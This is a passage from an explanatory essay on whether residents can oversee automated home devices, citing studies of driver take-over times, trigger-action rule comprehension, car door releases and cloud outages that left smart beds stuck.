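An automatic valve can also mistake a long shower for a burst pipe. If each litre of escaped water does £20 of damage, a burst would cost a resident who closes the stopcock by hand £1,600 and the owner of an automatic valve about £33. The valve would therefore save about £1,567 per burst, or about £31 a year if a pipe bursts once in 50 years.

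If a false closure costs £5 in annoyance, the valve is worth having as long as there are no more than six false closures a year. But if someone has to come home from work to reopen it, at a cost of £40, even one a year is too many. These calculations leave out the price of the valve and the much larger floods that happen when nobody is home. Including them could easily reverse the result.

Letting the resident cancel the closure would avoid some of the mistakes. The valve could sound a warning and close 30 seconds later unless someone stops it, which would raise the water lost in a real burst from under 2 litres to about 7. A person in the shower might well cancel in time, especially with a button in the bathroom, and if the house is empty, the valve closes anyway. This veto, like level 6 on the automation scale, suits a leak because waiting half a minute does little harm, but it would not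 suit a car's emergency brakes.

If a fire sprinkler draws water through the shutoff valve, the software could classify the sudden flow as a burst pipe and cut off the water during a fire. An installer can prevent this by putting the valve on a branch that does not feed the sprinkler.

### How quickly drivers take over

The best measurements of how fast people step in come from experiments on automated driving. In some cars the driver must keep watching the road while the software steers and brakes, but in more automated ones the driver may do something else until the car issues a take-over request, such as a sound or a vibrating seat. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined take-over time as the time from the request, or from the event on the road that called for action, until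 the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to step in, during which a car at 120 kilometres an hour travels about 90 metres. Averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the slowest condition, drivers had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it.

The table gives differences from studies that compared two conditions directly. The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies.

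| Condition | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower |
| Reading or watching something, hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Able to anticipate the request | 0.54 s faster |
| Any request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
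| Second take-over, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers who are in no hurry check their mirrors and adjust their position before taking over, so they may be able to respond faster than they do. They found no clear effect of age, perhaps because older drivers compensate for slower reactions by being more cautious. They also cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the wheel than to perceive and think about the request, which in the pipe example corresponds to taking longer to reach the control than to understand the problem.

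A later meta-analysis of 42 papers, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, classifies drivers' side tasks by whether they are visual, auditory, motor or mental. A game on a phone can be all four, so a rule that keeps the driver's hands free may be more useful than one that bans "distraction".

A three-second warning can still be too short even if drivers respond in 2.72 seconds on average, because accidents depend on the slowest responses and the averages leave out drivers who never reacted. If 999 in 1,000 drivers take over in time, a million urgent requests still leave 1,000 cars with nobody in control. A fast response can also be a bad one, such as a violent swerve. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to recommend a safe warning time. They cite one earlier review in which less than 7 seconds was considered too short for a fully distracted driver, and another in which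 10 seconds seemed adequate.

Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. A participant in a simulator knows she can't be hurt, which might make her react more slowly than on a real road. But she also knows that researchers are watching her, and she may expect something to happen.

Drivers' response times do not carry over to homes. A driver sits within reach of the wheel and the brake and knows she has to respond. A resident may be asleep upstairs, in the garden or abroad, and in a family each person may assume that someone else has dealt with the alarm. Home emergencies also vary more than driving emergencies. A burst pipe, a smell of gas and a jammed door need different responses at different controls.

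The direction of some effects probably carries over. A sleeping resident is more likely to notice a loud alarm than a message on a screen, a parent carrying a baby will be slower to reach a valve, and someone who has turned off the water before should be faster the next time.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

People get better at stepping in through practice, but reliable automation gives them little of it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may increase the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers automate the ordinary work and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator then spends most of her time watching, so her skills fade, and when she has to take over, the plant is already behaving abnormally.

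Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) explain in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a solution that makes a problem bigger instead of smaller. Better automation handles more of the easy cases and leaves people with rarer and harder ones. Bainbridge concluded that the human operator's contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

The same thing could happen with the leak valve. After ten years without a flood, the household may have forgotten where the stopcock is, and the stopcock may have seized. If the motor on the automatic valve then fails, they could lose far more water than the 80 litres they would have lost without the automatic valve.

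The comparison with industry is imperfect because plant operators start with training, whereas most residents never learned the skill. Residents also need much less of it. Finding the stopcock and turning it twice a year would keep the resident in practice and the valve working. Zhang and colleagues similarly think that preparing and training drivers would do more good than inventing new kinds of take-over request.

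Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly to systems that run alone for years and then need a person to take over, as in Want, Pering and Tennenhouse's plan to involve people only in critical decisions. It applies much less to a circuit breaker, because nobody has to take over in the fraction of a second before it trips. If an emergency develops too fast for people to respond, a designer should either make the system handle all of it automatically or have it hand over early enough for an unpractised person to succeed.

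### Car doors that people could not open

A person in a burning car knows without an alarm or an explanation that she has to get out. If the door opens electrically and the car has lost power, nearly all of the delay comes from finding and reaching another way to open it.

Tesla and other carmakers sell cars with flush handles and electric latches. Occupants normally press a button to open the door, but the button does not work if a crash or a flat battery has cut the power. They then have to use a mechanical release, if the door has one. Claims Journal's *US to Begin Work on New Car Door Safety Rules After Deaths* (2026), a Bloomberg report, counts at least 15 deaths in a dozen incidents in which occupants or rescuers could not open the doors of a Tesla that had crashed and caught fire. It is unclear how many of those who died would have lived if the doors had opened, but in several cases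 people survived the impact and were then killed or badly hurt by the fire.

*Big Changes Are Coming to Electric Vehicle Door Handles* quotes a complaint in which a driver described such an escape to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). After a head-on collision in Georgia, his 2022 Model 3 lost power and the interior caught fire. He did not know where the mechanical release was, because it was unlabelled and nobody had shown it to him when he collected the car. With a broken hip and a broken arm, he climbed into the back and broke a window with his legs.

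The mechanical release in his car was a lever in front of the window switches on the front doors. The back doors had no mechanical release, according to NHTSA's *Emergency egress controls are not readily accessible and clearly identifiable* (2026). The owner's manual shows where the lever is and how to pull it, but that is little help to a driver who first needs the information while the car is on fire, and no help to a passenger who has never seen the manual.

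The driver asked for a defect investigation, and in July 2026 NHTSA refused. It had found one complaint about the release, his own, among about 179,000 cars of that model and year. The count is weak evidence of how dangerous the design is, since an owner has no reason to look for the lever until the power fails. The agency also pointed out that the federal standard for door locks has no requirements for the location or labeling of an emergency release. The standard is mainly meant to keep doors shut in a crash so that people are not thrown out.

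In a separate US investigation, described in NHTSA's *Electronic door handles become inoperative* (2025), nine owners of 2021 Model Y cars had reported that they could not open a door from outside. The most common reports came from parents who had just put a child in the back seat or were about to take one out. Four owners broke a window. None reported seeing a low-battery warning beforehand.

These parents could see the child and knew what they wanted to do, but the car had no manual way in from outside. The official method was to apply 12 volts from another power source to two points on the car's exterior, which few people could do in a hot car park with a child inside. A small child may be unable to reach or work the inside releases. By October 2025 the number of reports had risen to 16, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25010-01* (2025), a letter in which the agency asks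 Tesla how it plans to get trapped occupants out when the battery is low.

NHTSA rejected the Georgia driver's request but agreed at the same time to start work on a rule for all new vehicles, in response to another petition that asked for a "robust and obvious" way out. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told Claims Journal that he did not expect manufacturers to have to comply before 2030, even if the work went quickly. Digital Trends' *Tesla’s hidden door problem might end up fixing every car in America* reports that a bill in Congress, the SAFE Exit Act, had not passed by July, and that some Teslas sold in China already have more prominent mechanical releases. As of October 2026, the US has begun to write a rule but has none in force.

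China has moved faster and will ban concealed door handles from 2027, under a standard that also requires mechanical releases. On 21 August 2026, Tesla and eight other carmakers announced recalls of about 4.3 million cars there, 2.98 million of them Teslas, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla and others begin record vehicle recall in China* (2026). Most of the recalls concern mechanical releases that people may struggle to find or use after a crash. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 3M Vehicles In China Over Door Handle Safety Risks* (2026) reports that the regulator was also worried about rescuers being unable to get in.

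The carmakers will add warning labels, and Tesla will also send out a software update that lowers the windows automatically after a collision. A label helps occupants find the lever faster, though less so in smoke or darkness. Lowered windows let occupants get out without finding the lever and give rescuers a way in, but this works only if the car still has power and the window motors still work. The labels are most useful when the software fails to lower the windows.

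The doors are a strong counterexample to the claim that user control is infeasible because people are slow or untrained. With an ordinary handle linked to the latch by a cable, a passenger with no technical knowledge could have opened the door in about a second. The designers replaced that handle with a mechanism that is faster in normal use but much slower in an emergency.

### An alarm that was too easy to silence

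Making a control quicker to use can also make it easier to trigger by accident. The smart-home company Nest sold a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm called Protect, which had a feature called Wave that let people silence it by waving an arm. Someone who had burnt the toast didn't have to climb on a chair to press a button. In 2014 Nest found that other movements near the alarm could activate Wave by accident, which might delay the warning in a real fire. It stopped selling the alarm and turned Wave off with a software update.

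Someone who silences an alarm by accident may not know that she has done so. Smoke makes accidental silencing more likely, because people in a smoky room tend to wave their arms and hurry about. The gesture Nest chose was therefore easy to confuse with the way people behave during a fire.

People who can't stop a false smoke alarm may take out the battery and forget to put it back. A button that silences the alarm for a few minutes is a better compromise than making the alarm hard to silence, particularly if thicker smoke overrides the button. Silencing the alarm still takes a deliberate press, and the alarm turns back on automatically.

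A car door's emergency lever, by contrast, should be easy to find and pull, because someone who can't find it in a fire may die. Pulling it by mistake in a parked car only opens the door. An accidental pull is more serious at speed, so carmakers have to guard against that too, but hiding the lever is a poor way to do it. How easy a control should be to operate depends on whether an accidental use or a failed attempt would do more harm.

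### When stopping is dangerous

Even a quick and deliberate stop can make things worse. A safe state is the condition a system should enter when someone stops it or it fails, and this is often not the same as being switched off. Cutting the power to a car in the fast lane of a motorway leaves it stopped in the path of the traffic behind it.

Most machines in the European Union must have an emergency stop, but their designers still have to decide how it works. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three categories of stop:

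- **Category 0** cuts the power to the moving parts at once, so they coast to a halt or a brake stops them.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled halt, then cuts it.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0, which cuts power immediately, or category 1, which uses power to stop the machine and then cuts it. A heavy blade may spin for several seconds after it loses power, so category 1 is safer if the motor can brake the blade in one second. Category 2 leaves the power on after the machine stops. It suits an ordinary pause in which the motor has to hold something in position, but not an emergency, because the machine could move again if the software fails.

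Cutting the power to a hoist that is lifting a disabled person out of bed must not let her fall. A brake that clamps shut when the power goes off will hold her up, but it will also leave her stuck in the air, so her carer needs a way to lower the hoist by hand.

Locks involve a similar choice. A magnetic lock needs current to stay shut, so it opens when the power fails, which lets people out in a fire but may also let a burglar in. Other electric locks need current to open, so they stay locked in a power cut. They keep burglars out but can trap residents who have no other way to open the door.

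For most front doors, a designer can avoid the choice by keeping the outside locked when there is no power and having the inside handle always draw back the bolt mechanically. An ordinary key on the outside lets in a resident whose phone is dead, or a neighbour who has heard the alarm. The Model Y had no equivalent of that key.

The table gives reasonable choices for some household devices. They are suggestions, and a particular home might need something different.

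| Device | Safe state without power | Manual fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Front door | Locked outside, openable inside | Inside handle and outside key |
| Gas valve in a boiler | Closed | Gas tap at the meter |
| Automatic water valve | Left as it was | Lever on the valve |
| Stairlift | Held by a brake | Hand winder, or a backup battery |
| Garage door | Stopped, without dropping | Cord that disconnects the motor |
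| Smoke alarm | Still working, on a battery | None, so it needs regular testing |

The right state can also depend on who is in the house. A front door that always opens from inside lets the father with dementia escape a fire, but it also lets him walk out at two in the morning. His daughter could have the door wake her when it opens. Like the resident with the burst pipe, she would then have to compare the time she needs to wake, understand the message and drive over with how long he can safely be outside. She may have time on a mild night in a quiet village. In January beside a main road she probably does not, and a neighbour with a key would be a better person to wake.

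A manual fallback also has to suit the weakest person who may need it. A stiff lever behind a washing machine needs no software, network or mains power, but someone with arthritis may be unable to move it. A fallback that depends on an app can fail along with the main system, because the company's server can go down at any time. The simplest check is to switch off the router and the mains one afternoon and ask everyone in the household, including the children, to get out of the front door and turn off the water.

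## Whether lay users can predict what their devices will do

A resident who cannot tell what the system is about to do gains little from having time to step in. She has to predict its behaviour when she sets it up, and later she needs to know what it should have done to notice that it did something else. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on trigger-action rules, because researchers can compare what people expect a written rule to do with what it does.

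### How quickly the possibilities multiply

The average UK household has more than ten connected devices, according to CREST's *If This Then What*. Ten devices that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, and thirty have 2³⁰, or more than a billion. Checking one combination a second would take 17 minutes for ten devices and 34 years for thirty.

A device's behaviour is hard to predict when it depends on what other devices are doing, and people write rules to create that dependence. A large number of possible states does not by itself make a house unpredictable. A house with thirty ordinary light switches has more than a billion states, but nobody finds it confusing because each switch works its own lamp regardless of the others.

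Twenty rules form 190 pairs, any of which might interact, though most will not. If the rules are divided evenly among five devices, only 30 pairs control the same device. But rules for different devices can also interact, when one rule's action triggers another. McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, give the example of a rule that unlocks the door when the resident nears home and another that turns off the security camera when the door is unlocked. Either rule might seem sensible alone, but together they stop the camera recording whenever she approaches the house. To find such chains, she would have to think through what each rule causes. Chains can also involve three rules, and twenty rules contain 1,140 groups of three.

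### Events and states

People can wrongly predict what even a single rule will do. For example, a woman might write "when the temperature falls below 18 and I am home, turn on the heating", then go out for the day with the heating off.

| Time | Temperature | Where she is | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 am | 20 | Leaving | Nothing |
| 1 pm | Falls below 18 | Out | Nothing, because she is not home |
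| 6 pm | 16 | Arriving | Nothing, because the temperature fell below 18 five hours ago |
| 10 pm | 15 | Home | Nothing |

The heating stays off all evening, however cold the house gets. "Falls below 18" is an event, a change at one moment, while "I am home" is a state, a condition that is true or false at any time. The rule acts only if the state is true when the event happens. A second rule, "when I arrive home and the temperature is below 18, turn on the heating", would cover her return. Neither rule turns the heating off again.

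Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, drew these distinctions and described a similar difficulty with actions. Sending an email is instantaneous and brewing coffee ends by itself, but a light turned on by a rule stays on until something turns it off. They also noted that a rule with two events, such as "if the doorbell rings and the sun sets", would almost never run, because both events would have to happen at the same instant.

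At the time, IFTTT ("If This Then That"), a popular online service for writing such rules, allowed only one event as the trigger. This limit made the woman's mistake impossible, but it also prevented useful rules, such as one that sends an alert if a sensor detects motion while the owner is out.

Better wording may help less than designers hope. In *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, a study of 85 non-programmers, participants tended to prefer "when" for events and "while" for states. But "when", like "if", may not help people tell an event from a state. The woman's rule begins with "when", but she could still reasonably have expected it to warm the house on her return.

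### Writing rules

Many people can write simple rules correctly. In 2014 Blase Ur and colleagues at Brown and Carnegie Mellon universities presented surveys and experiments on trigger-action programming, and concluded that it is a powerful and intuitive way to instruct a smart home (Brown CS Blog, 2014). According to Huang and Cakmak, people who used the team's interface, which allowed several triggers in one rule, created the requested rules correctly about 80 per cent of the time. Ur and colleagues also asked people what they wanted a smart home to do, and found that trigger-action rules could express every request that needed programming.

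A success rate of 80 per cent, though good for a single rule, is poor for a house that runs many. If each of 20 rules independently had an 80 per cent chance of being right, a resident could expect four faulty ones, and the chance of having none would be about 1 per cent. Real households probably do better, since people notice and correct some faults. Their rules may be simpler or harder than those in an experiment.

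Huang and Cakmak first asked 60 people in the United States, just over half of whom had never programmed, to read rules and say when each would act. When the trigger was a single event, 76 per cent of answers said the rule would act as soon as the event happened. When the trigger was a single state, such as "it is raining", only 37 per cent said the rule would act as soon as the state became true, and many people thought it could act at any time while the state lasted. People did best on rules that combined one event with one state, for which 85 per cent of answers said the rule would act when the event happened, as long as the state was true.

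The 60 participants disagreed most about when a rule's action would end. Between 31 and 36 of them, depending on the rule, thought that lights turned on by an event would stay on, but only 18 to 22 thought so when a state had turned them on.

In a second study, 42 people wrote rules in an interface modelled on IFTTT, then answered questions about rules that others had written. The table shows some of the results.

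| Task | Gave the expected answer | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email if someone is in the house during working hours | 71% | Leaving out the hours |
| Send an email on days when the user reaches work by nine | 29% | Combining two events: arriving, and the clock turning nine |
| Turn the heating on in cold weather and keep it off otherwise | 14% | Leaving out the rule that turns it off |
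| Say what happens to someone who gets home at 5 pm if the rule turns on the lights for arrivals between 6 and 11 pm | 57% | Expecting the lights to come on later |

The question about the lights has the same structure as the cold house example. The event happens first, the state becomes true afterwards, and the rule does nothing. More than four in ten participants expected it to act. This result is compatible with the 85 per cent from the first study, because in the earlier questions people only had to choose a general description of when such a rule acts, whereas here they had to work out that it would not act in a particular case.

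Some of these mistakes are disagreements with the designer about what a rule means. Given the rule "if it is snowing, then turn the thermostat to 75 degrees" (24°C), 36 per cent of participants thought the thermostat would turn off when the snow stopped. That is a fair reading of the English, and a designer could have made the software work that way, but it would then have surprised the other 64 per cent. Two people in the same household could read the same rule differently and have no reason to ask each other about it.

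Participants also had no working house to learn from. Someone whose lights stay on all night will soon discover that her rule does not turn them off. She then needs to be able to work out why and fix the rule.

### Finding the fault

People seem to have the most trouble predicting what a rule will do when it is faulty and needs correcting. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming (2019)* describes an online study in which 153 people read sets of rules, half of which contained a fault. The faults fell into ten classes, which involved timing, the order in which rules run and mistaken expectations. For most of the classes, people found it harder to predict what the rules would do when a fault was present. Perhaps they recognised what the rules were meant to do and assumed that this would happen.

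*Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence on repairing rules. Thirty people worked on five faulty sets of rules in a computer simulation of a house with 162 devices. They could walk around the simulated house and see the rules go wrong, for example when a blind opened while the occupants were asleep. Twenty had help from software that suggested repairs, while the other ten had only an ordinary rule editor, as most smart-home owners do.

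Without help, five of the ten fully solved the easiest task, which required only changing the time at which a light came on. No more than two succeeded on each of the other four tasks, and on three of those, most of the ten got the answer completely wrong.

In 21 of the 50 unaided sessions, participants misunderstood the parts of a rule, and none of those sessions ended in a full repair. A tutorial had explained that rules had the form "if" an event happens, "while" a state is true, "then" do something. Some participants still thought that "if brightness goes below level 3" applied for as long as the room was dark. Others added "while the clock is 10 pm" to a rule, expecting it to act at ten as well as at its usual times, but this stopped the rule from acting almost altogether. One participant wrote a rule to arm the alarm at eleven "while the gate is closed" and thought it would also close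 the gate.

Participants also assumed connections that did not exist between rules. One rule opened a blind when the light faded, which was a nuisance at night. Some people tried to fix this by adding a rule that closed the blind at 10 pm, but the old rule could still open it again later. McCall and colleagues describe a more dangerous version of the same mistake. Bob has one rule that locks his door at 7 pm and another that unlocks it when he gets home. If he comes home at 8 pm, he may believe that the first rule will lock the door behind him, but that rule ran an hour earlier and will not run again until the next day.

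To predict what their devices will do, users need to understand the sensors as well as the rules. In 14 of the unaided sessions, participants chose devices that could not have solved the problem. Several mistook motion detectors for presence detectors, the same mistake that is built into the cold flat's heating.

The tasks were hard, with rules that the researchers had designed to be nearly right and to fail only occasionally. The unaided participants spent about five minutes on each task, and the groups were small. A resident can spend weeks on a rule that annoys her, but she may also have to wait weeks for it to fail again, and by then she may have forgotten what she changed.

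Zhang and colleagues found that participants with programming experience did somewhat better overall, but the correlation was weak (0.275) and just missed statistical significance. Experience even hindered participants on one task, closing a garage door automatically. Seven participants, six of whom had programmed before, gave up because they wanted a loop (a programming instruction that checks something repeatedly), which the rule language lacked. The solution was a single rule that closed the door when a sensor stopped detecting something. This weakens the argument that lay users need experts because they lack expertise, at least if that expertise is general programming rather than knowledge of the particular system.

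### When the task itself is worded badly

How well people do depends heavily on how they have to give the software instructions. In a survey by McCall and colleagues, 447 smart-home users filled in blanks in a sentence, instead of writing rules, to state what should always or never be true, such as that the windows should be closed while it rains. More than 90 per cent of participants wrote a suitable statement for some scenarios, but nobody did for others.

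Slides from the study show that 97 per cent of participants succeeded at the goal about the windows with one wording and 37 per cent with another. For keeping a tumble dryer from interrupting video calls, the figures were 75 and 12 per cent. The participants knew what they wanted in every case. Whether lay users "can't specify what they want" may therefore depend on the interface, and an experiment on a single interface cannot settle the question for all of them.

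The survey also asked about patterns that earlier researchers had classed as faults, such as rules that trigger one another. Participants did not always consider these undesirable. For example, a resident may want the door to unlock when she arrives and the unlocking to turn on the hall light. Whether a chain of rules is a fault depends on whether the resident intended it, which an inspector cannot tell from reading the rules.

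### A door lock that people could predict

Designers can also limit how instructions combine. In *Toward User-Centric Feature Composition for the Internet of Things*, Zave, Cheung and Yarosh (2015) gave an electronic front-door lock four features and ranked them.

| Rank | Feature | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keypad | Locks or unlocks the door on request, for one minute |
| 2 | Intruder defence | Keeps the door locked while sensors detect a possible intruder behind the house |
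| 3 | Hands-free entry | Unlocks the door for three minutes when a resident's car arrives |
| 4 | Night lock | Keeps the door locked at night |

At any moment, the lock follows the highest-ranked feature that has an instruction in force. If none has, the lock stays as it was. A resident who unlocks the door at midnight has a minute to go through it before the night lock feature locks it again. If she unlocks it at noon, it stays unlocked after the minute, because no other feature has an instruction in force to lock it.

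The keypad comes first even during an intruder alert, because such alerts are often false, and one set off by a squirrel should not lock the residents out. People also know more about the situation than the sensors can detect. If an intruder is chasing a family member towards the house, someone inside must be able to open the door. Zave and colleagues reach the same conclusion as Bohn and colleagues did with the driver outside the hospital, and build it into the order of the list.

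Another safeguard cancels a person's request if the system can't carry it out at once, so that it doesn't take effect late. Suppose a resident drives home while the squirrel is setting off the alert. She finds the front door locked and goes round to the back. If the system delayed hands-free entry until the alert ended, the front door would then unlock with nobody there to notice.

In a pilot study, 20 employees of a large American company, from departments such as finance, law and marketing, read a 350-word manual and then said whether the door would be locked in each of 20 scenarios. They were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Their occupation and experience with technology made almost no difference to their accuracy.

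This is the best evidence that lay users can understand how several automatic features interact, but the study may have measured how sensible the lock was as much as how well people understood it. Zave and colleagues also asked what the lock should ideally do, and its behaviour matched what most people wanted almost perfectly. A participant who ignored the manual and answered with her own preference would have scored well. This may not matter much to the lock's owner, since a device that does what she would expect needs little explaining, but it would matter in unusual cases where the lock does something she doesn't want. An error rate of 12 per cent is also high when the question is whether the front door is locked.

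The ranking scales better than rules that people write separately. With 20 features for one device, a single ordered list decides in advance which feature takes priority in each of the 190 possible pairs. It doesn't address chains between devices, such as the unlocked door that turns off the camera. It also suits only devices that take one setting at a time, such as a lock or a thermostat. Somebody still has to choose the order.

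### Whether explanations help

If people cannot predict what a system will do, an explanation afterwards might still help. Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami argued in 2009 that answers to "why" and "why not" questions make systems that act on sensor data easier to understand. In the cold flat, the answer to "why did the heating go off?" would have been that the hall had been quiet for ninety minutes and the phone was six kilometres away. The woman would have known at once what was wrong, even without knowing how the software combined the two facts.

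The owner of the faulty heating rule needs an answer to "why not?", because nothing happened. A useful answer would be that the temperature fell below 18 at one o'clock, when she was out. This is harder to provide than an answer to "why?", because there are countless things the house did not do and the software has to identify which one she means. Both kinds of answer depend on her noticing that something is wrong and asking.

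Studies of rule repair suggest that knowing the details of the situation helps people more than knowing which rule is faulty. McCall and colleagues gave participants one of three kinds of feedback on a faulty set of rules: which rule was involved, the rule and the state of the home at the time, or the full sequence of events leading to the problem. People did best when they had some information about the state of the home. In *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019), 15 people used a program that flagged possible problems and let them run their rules one step at a time. The program helped them identify and understand the problems, though an exploratory study of that size can't show how much the stepping contributed.

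Most devices in real homes explain very little. In *Studying Breakdowns in Interactions with Smart Speakers*, Avdic and Vermeulen (2019) surveyed 117 people about voice-controlled speakers such as the Amazon Echo and interviewed 12 owners. Some owners thought of the device as a "dumb" speaker, while others, who had a technical background, described speech recognition in detail. When the speaker misunderstood them, owners tended to walk up to it and repeat the command or get out their phones, but neither revealed what had gone wrong.

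One man's speaker stopped recognising his request to turn on a light in one room, though the same request had worked the month before. He assumed an update was responsible but could not tell whether it came from the maker of the speaker or the maker of the lamps. An explanation from either company's software might not have helped him, because each company's software could accurately report that its own part was working.

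Another participant was on holiday when his speaker turned on the lights at home. He could see on his phone that they were on but could not turn them off, and they stayed on for a week. He worried about what would have happened if the speaker had turned on an oven. His problem, like Talarico's with the locked thermostat, was more a lack of control than a lack of explanation.

Three of the twelve owners suggested that a speaker could offer alternative interpretations of what they had said, and the others liked the idea when asked. A question such as "did you mean the bedroom or the bathroom?" shows what the speaker has understood before it acts, so the user can correct it without having to predict what it will do. Avdic and Vermeulen did not test this.

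A device's behavior is harder to explain when it comes from a learned model, because there is no rule to quote. A short explanation that omits most of the factors that influenced the device's action could lead the resident to expect the wrong behavior next time.

### What people can and cannot foresee

Lay users can usually predict what a single rule will do when it responds to an event with an immediate, visible action, such as turning on a light when the doorbell rings. They can often still do so when the rule has an added condition. They are much worse at predicting when a rule will do nothing, when an action will not end by itself, or when one rule will undo or trigger another. Most cannot fix a moderately complicated set of rules in a few minutes without help, and some people who can program also fail.

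These findings support the claim that lay users cannot fully oversee an intelligent home, since supervising it means knowing what it ought to be doing. They give much less support to the idea that the obstacle is lack of training, because the wording of a screen changed success rates by 60 percentage points, and a ranked list let office workers with no special knowledge predict how four features would combine. The experiments also tested only rules that people could read. They don't show how well residents can predict a thermostat that sets its own schedule, which residents may do largely by habit, as they would with another person in the house.

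The device behaviors that are hardest to predict are also among the hardest to notice. People feel the cold when a heating rule does nothing, but Bob, asleep upstairs, gets no sign that his door is unlocked. He would be safer testing the rule for the door by coming home late one evening and trying the handle than by rereading it.

A resident also does not have to predict the whole system to control part of it. When Zave and colleagues asked participants how they would explain the lock to a guest staying for a week, the most common answer was to tell the guest about the keypad. This is good advice because the keypad takes priority over everything else, so a guest with the passcode can be sure of getting in whatever the car, the squirrel and the clock are doing.

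## Whether oversight can keep up with constant change

A guest who trusts a door's keypad is relying on software that the lock's maker can replace overnight. If an update gave the night lock priority over the keypad, the passcode would stop working after dark, though the door would look the same. What residents learn about their devices, and what experts certify about them, may therefore no longer be true after an update.

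### What changes, and who changes it

| Change | Example | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | A washing machine stops washing | The manufacturer |
| Cloud service | A server fails and a bed stays hot | The company that runs the server |
| Retrained or replaced model | An assistant responds differently to the same request | The assistant's maker |
| New device | A robot vacuum cleaner sets off the motion sensor | The resident |
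| Changed terms | Advertisements appear on a fridge already sold | The manufacturer |
| Ended support | A thermostat disappears from its owner's phone | The manufacturer |

Samsung's appliances have had several of these changes. In September 2025 the company confirmed to Fortune (2025) that it would show ads on the screens of some American fridges, which cost at least $1,799. In April 2026 an update stopped some of its washer-dryers from washing, and some owners had to factory-reset them several times to get them working again, according to Android Authority's *Samsung update failure leaves users without clean clothes* (2026). In September 2026 Fortune's *smart home* page carried a report of customers complaining about spoiled food after an update disabled their fridges.

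Manufacturers often release updates gradually. Samsung, for example, planned to send a new version of its voice assistant to laundry machines in phases from September 2026. During such a rollout, two neighbours with the same machine may have different software, so neither can rely on the other's experience.

### Why a check expires

When a resident tries the door handle or an engineer reads the lock's code, the result applies only to the current configuration, meaning the software on each device, the servers it uses, the rules and the other devices in the house. If any of these changes, the old result is only a guess about the new configuration, though it may be a good one because many updates alter very little.

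The guesses accumulate quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a home has 30 devices and each gets an update every 60 days on average. That makes half an update a day, or 3.5 a week. If the updates arrive independently, the chance of a week without any is e^−3.5, or about 3 per cent.

| What has to stay the same | Updates a year | Chance of an unchanged week |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 devices | 183 | 3% |
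| Lock, smoke alarm, boiler and water valve | 24 | 63% |
| Lock alone | 6 | 89% |

A manufacturer may update all its products together, so real updates are not fully independent. If the 30 devices came from five makers that each updated six devices at a time, the chance of an unchanged week would rise to 56 per cent, though each change would be larger. The figures also leave out changes on companies' servers, which can alter a device's behaviour without any update reaching the house.

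If one update in a hundred changes something the resident relies on, she can expect about two such changes a year. Testing each device for ten minutes after every update would take her 30 hours a year for the whole home, but only four hours for the lock, alarm, boiler and valve. Four hours is realistic for a careful household, but 30 is not, and those 30 hours don't include checking the 29 other devices that each updated device might affect.

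If experts certified the products instead, they would have to test each update before its release, which would delay urgent repairs.

### The beds that stayed hot

A device can also fail without any change to it. Eight Sleep's Pod is a bed system that heats and cools the sleeper and, in some versions, raises the head of the bed. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243*, the Pod reportedly relies on a learned model on remote servers to regulate the temperature. Those servers depended on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. A major AWS outage began at about 3 a.m. US Eastern time on 20 October 2025.

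The beds stayed at their previous settings, which their owners could not change. Some were left with the heat turned up and others stuck upright, according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*. One woman unplugged hers. Another owner complained of sweating because the heat would not go down, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Some of the beds stuck at an angle were a version that cost $5,049, according to WDEF's *Amazon Web Services Outage Causes Smart Beds To Overheat And Malfunction*.

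An engineer who inspected one of these beds on the Sunday would have found nothing wrong with it. The owners could supervise the bed, since they could feel that it was too hot, but they had no way to turn it down. Unplugging it stopped the heating but could not lower a raised bed.

Eight Sleep's chief executive apologised and promised to make the beds outage-proof. The day after the failure, the company began sending out an "outage mode" that lets the phone app communicate with the bed when the cloud service is down, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). Since this was a software update for beds already in people's homes, the beds could presumably have done this before.

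*AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea* reports a user's claim that Eight Sleep was already working on an offline mode after an outage in June. It also suggests a commercial reason for the delay, which is that the company needs subscription income and it is harder to get people to subscribe to a bed that works fully without the internet.

The outage mode is an improvement. Owners got it quickly because the company could update their beds remotely, but the company could also remove it with another remote update.

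### A setting that Amazon withdrew

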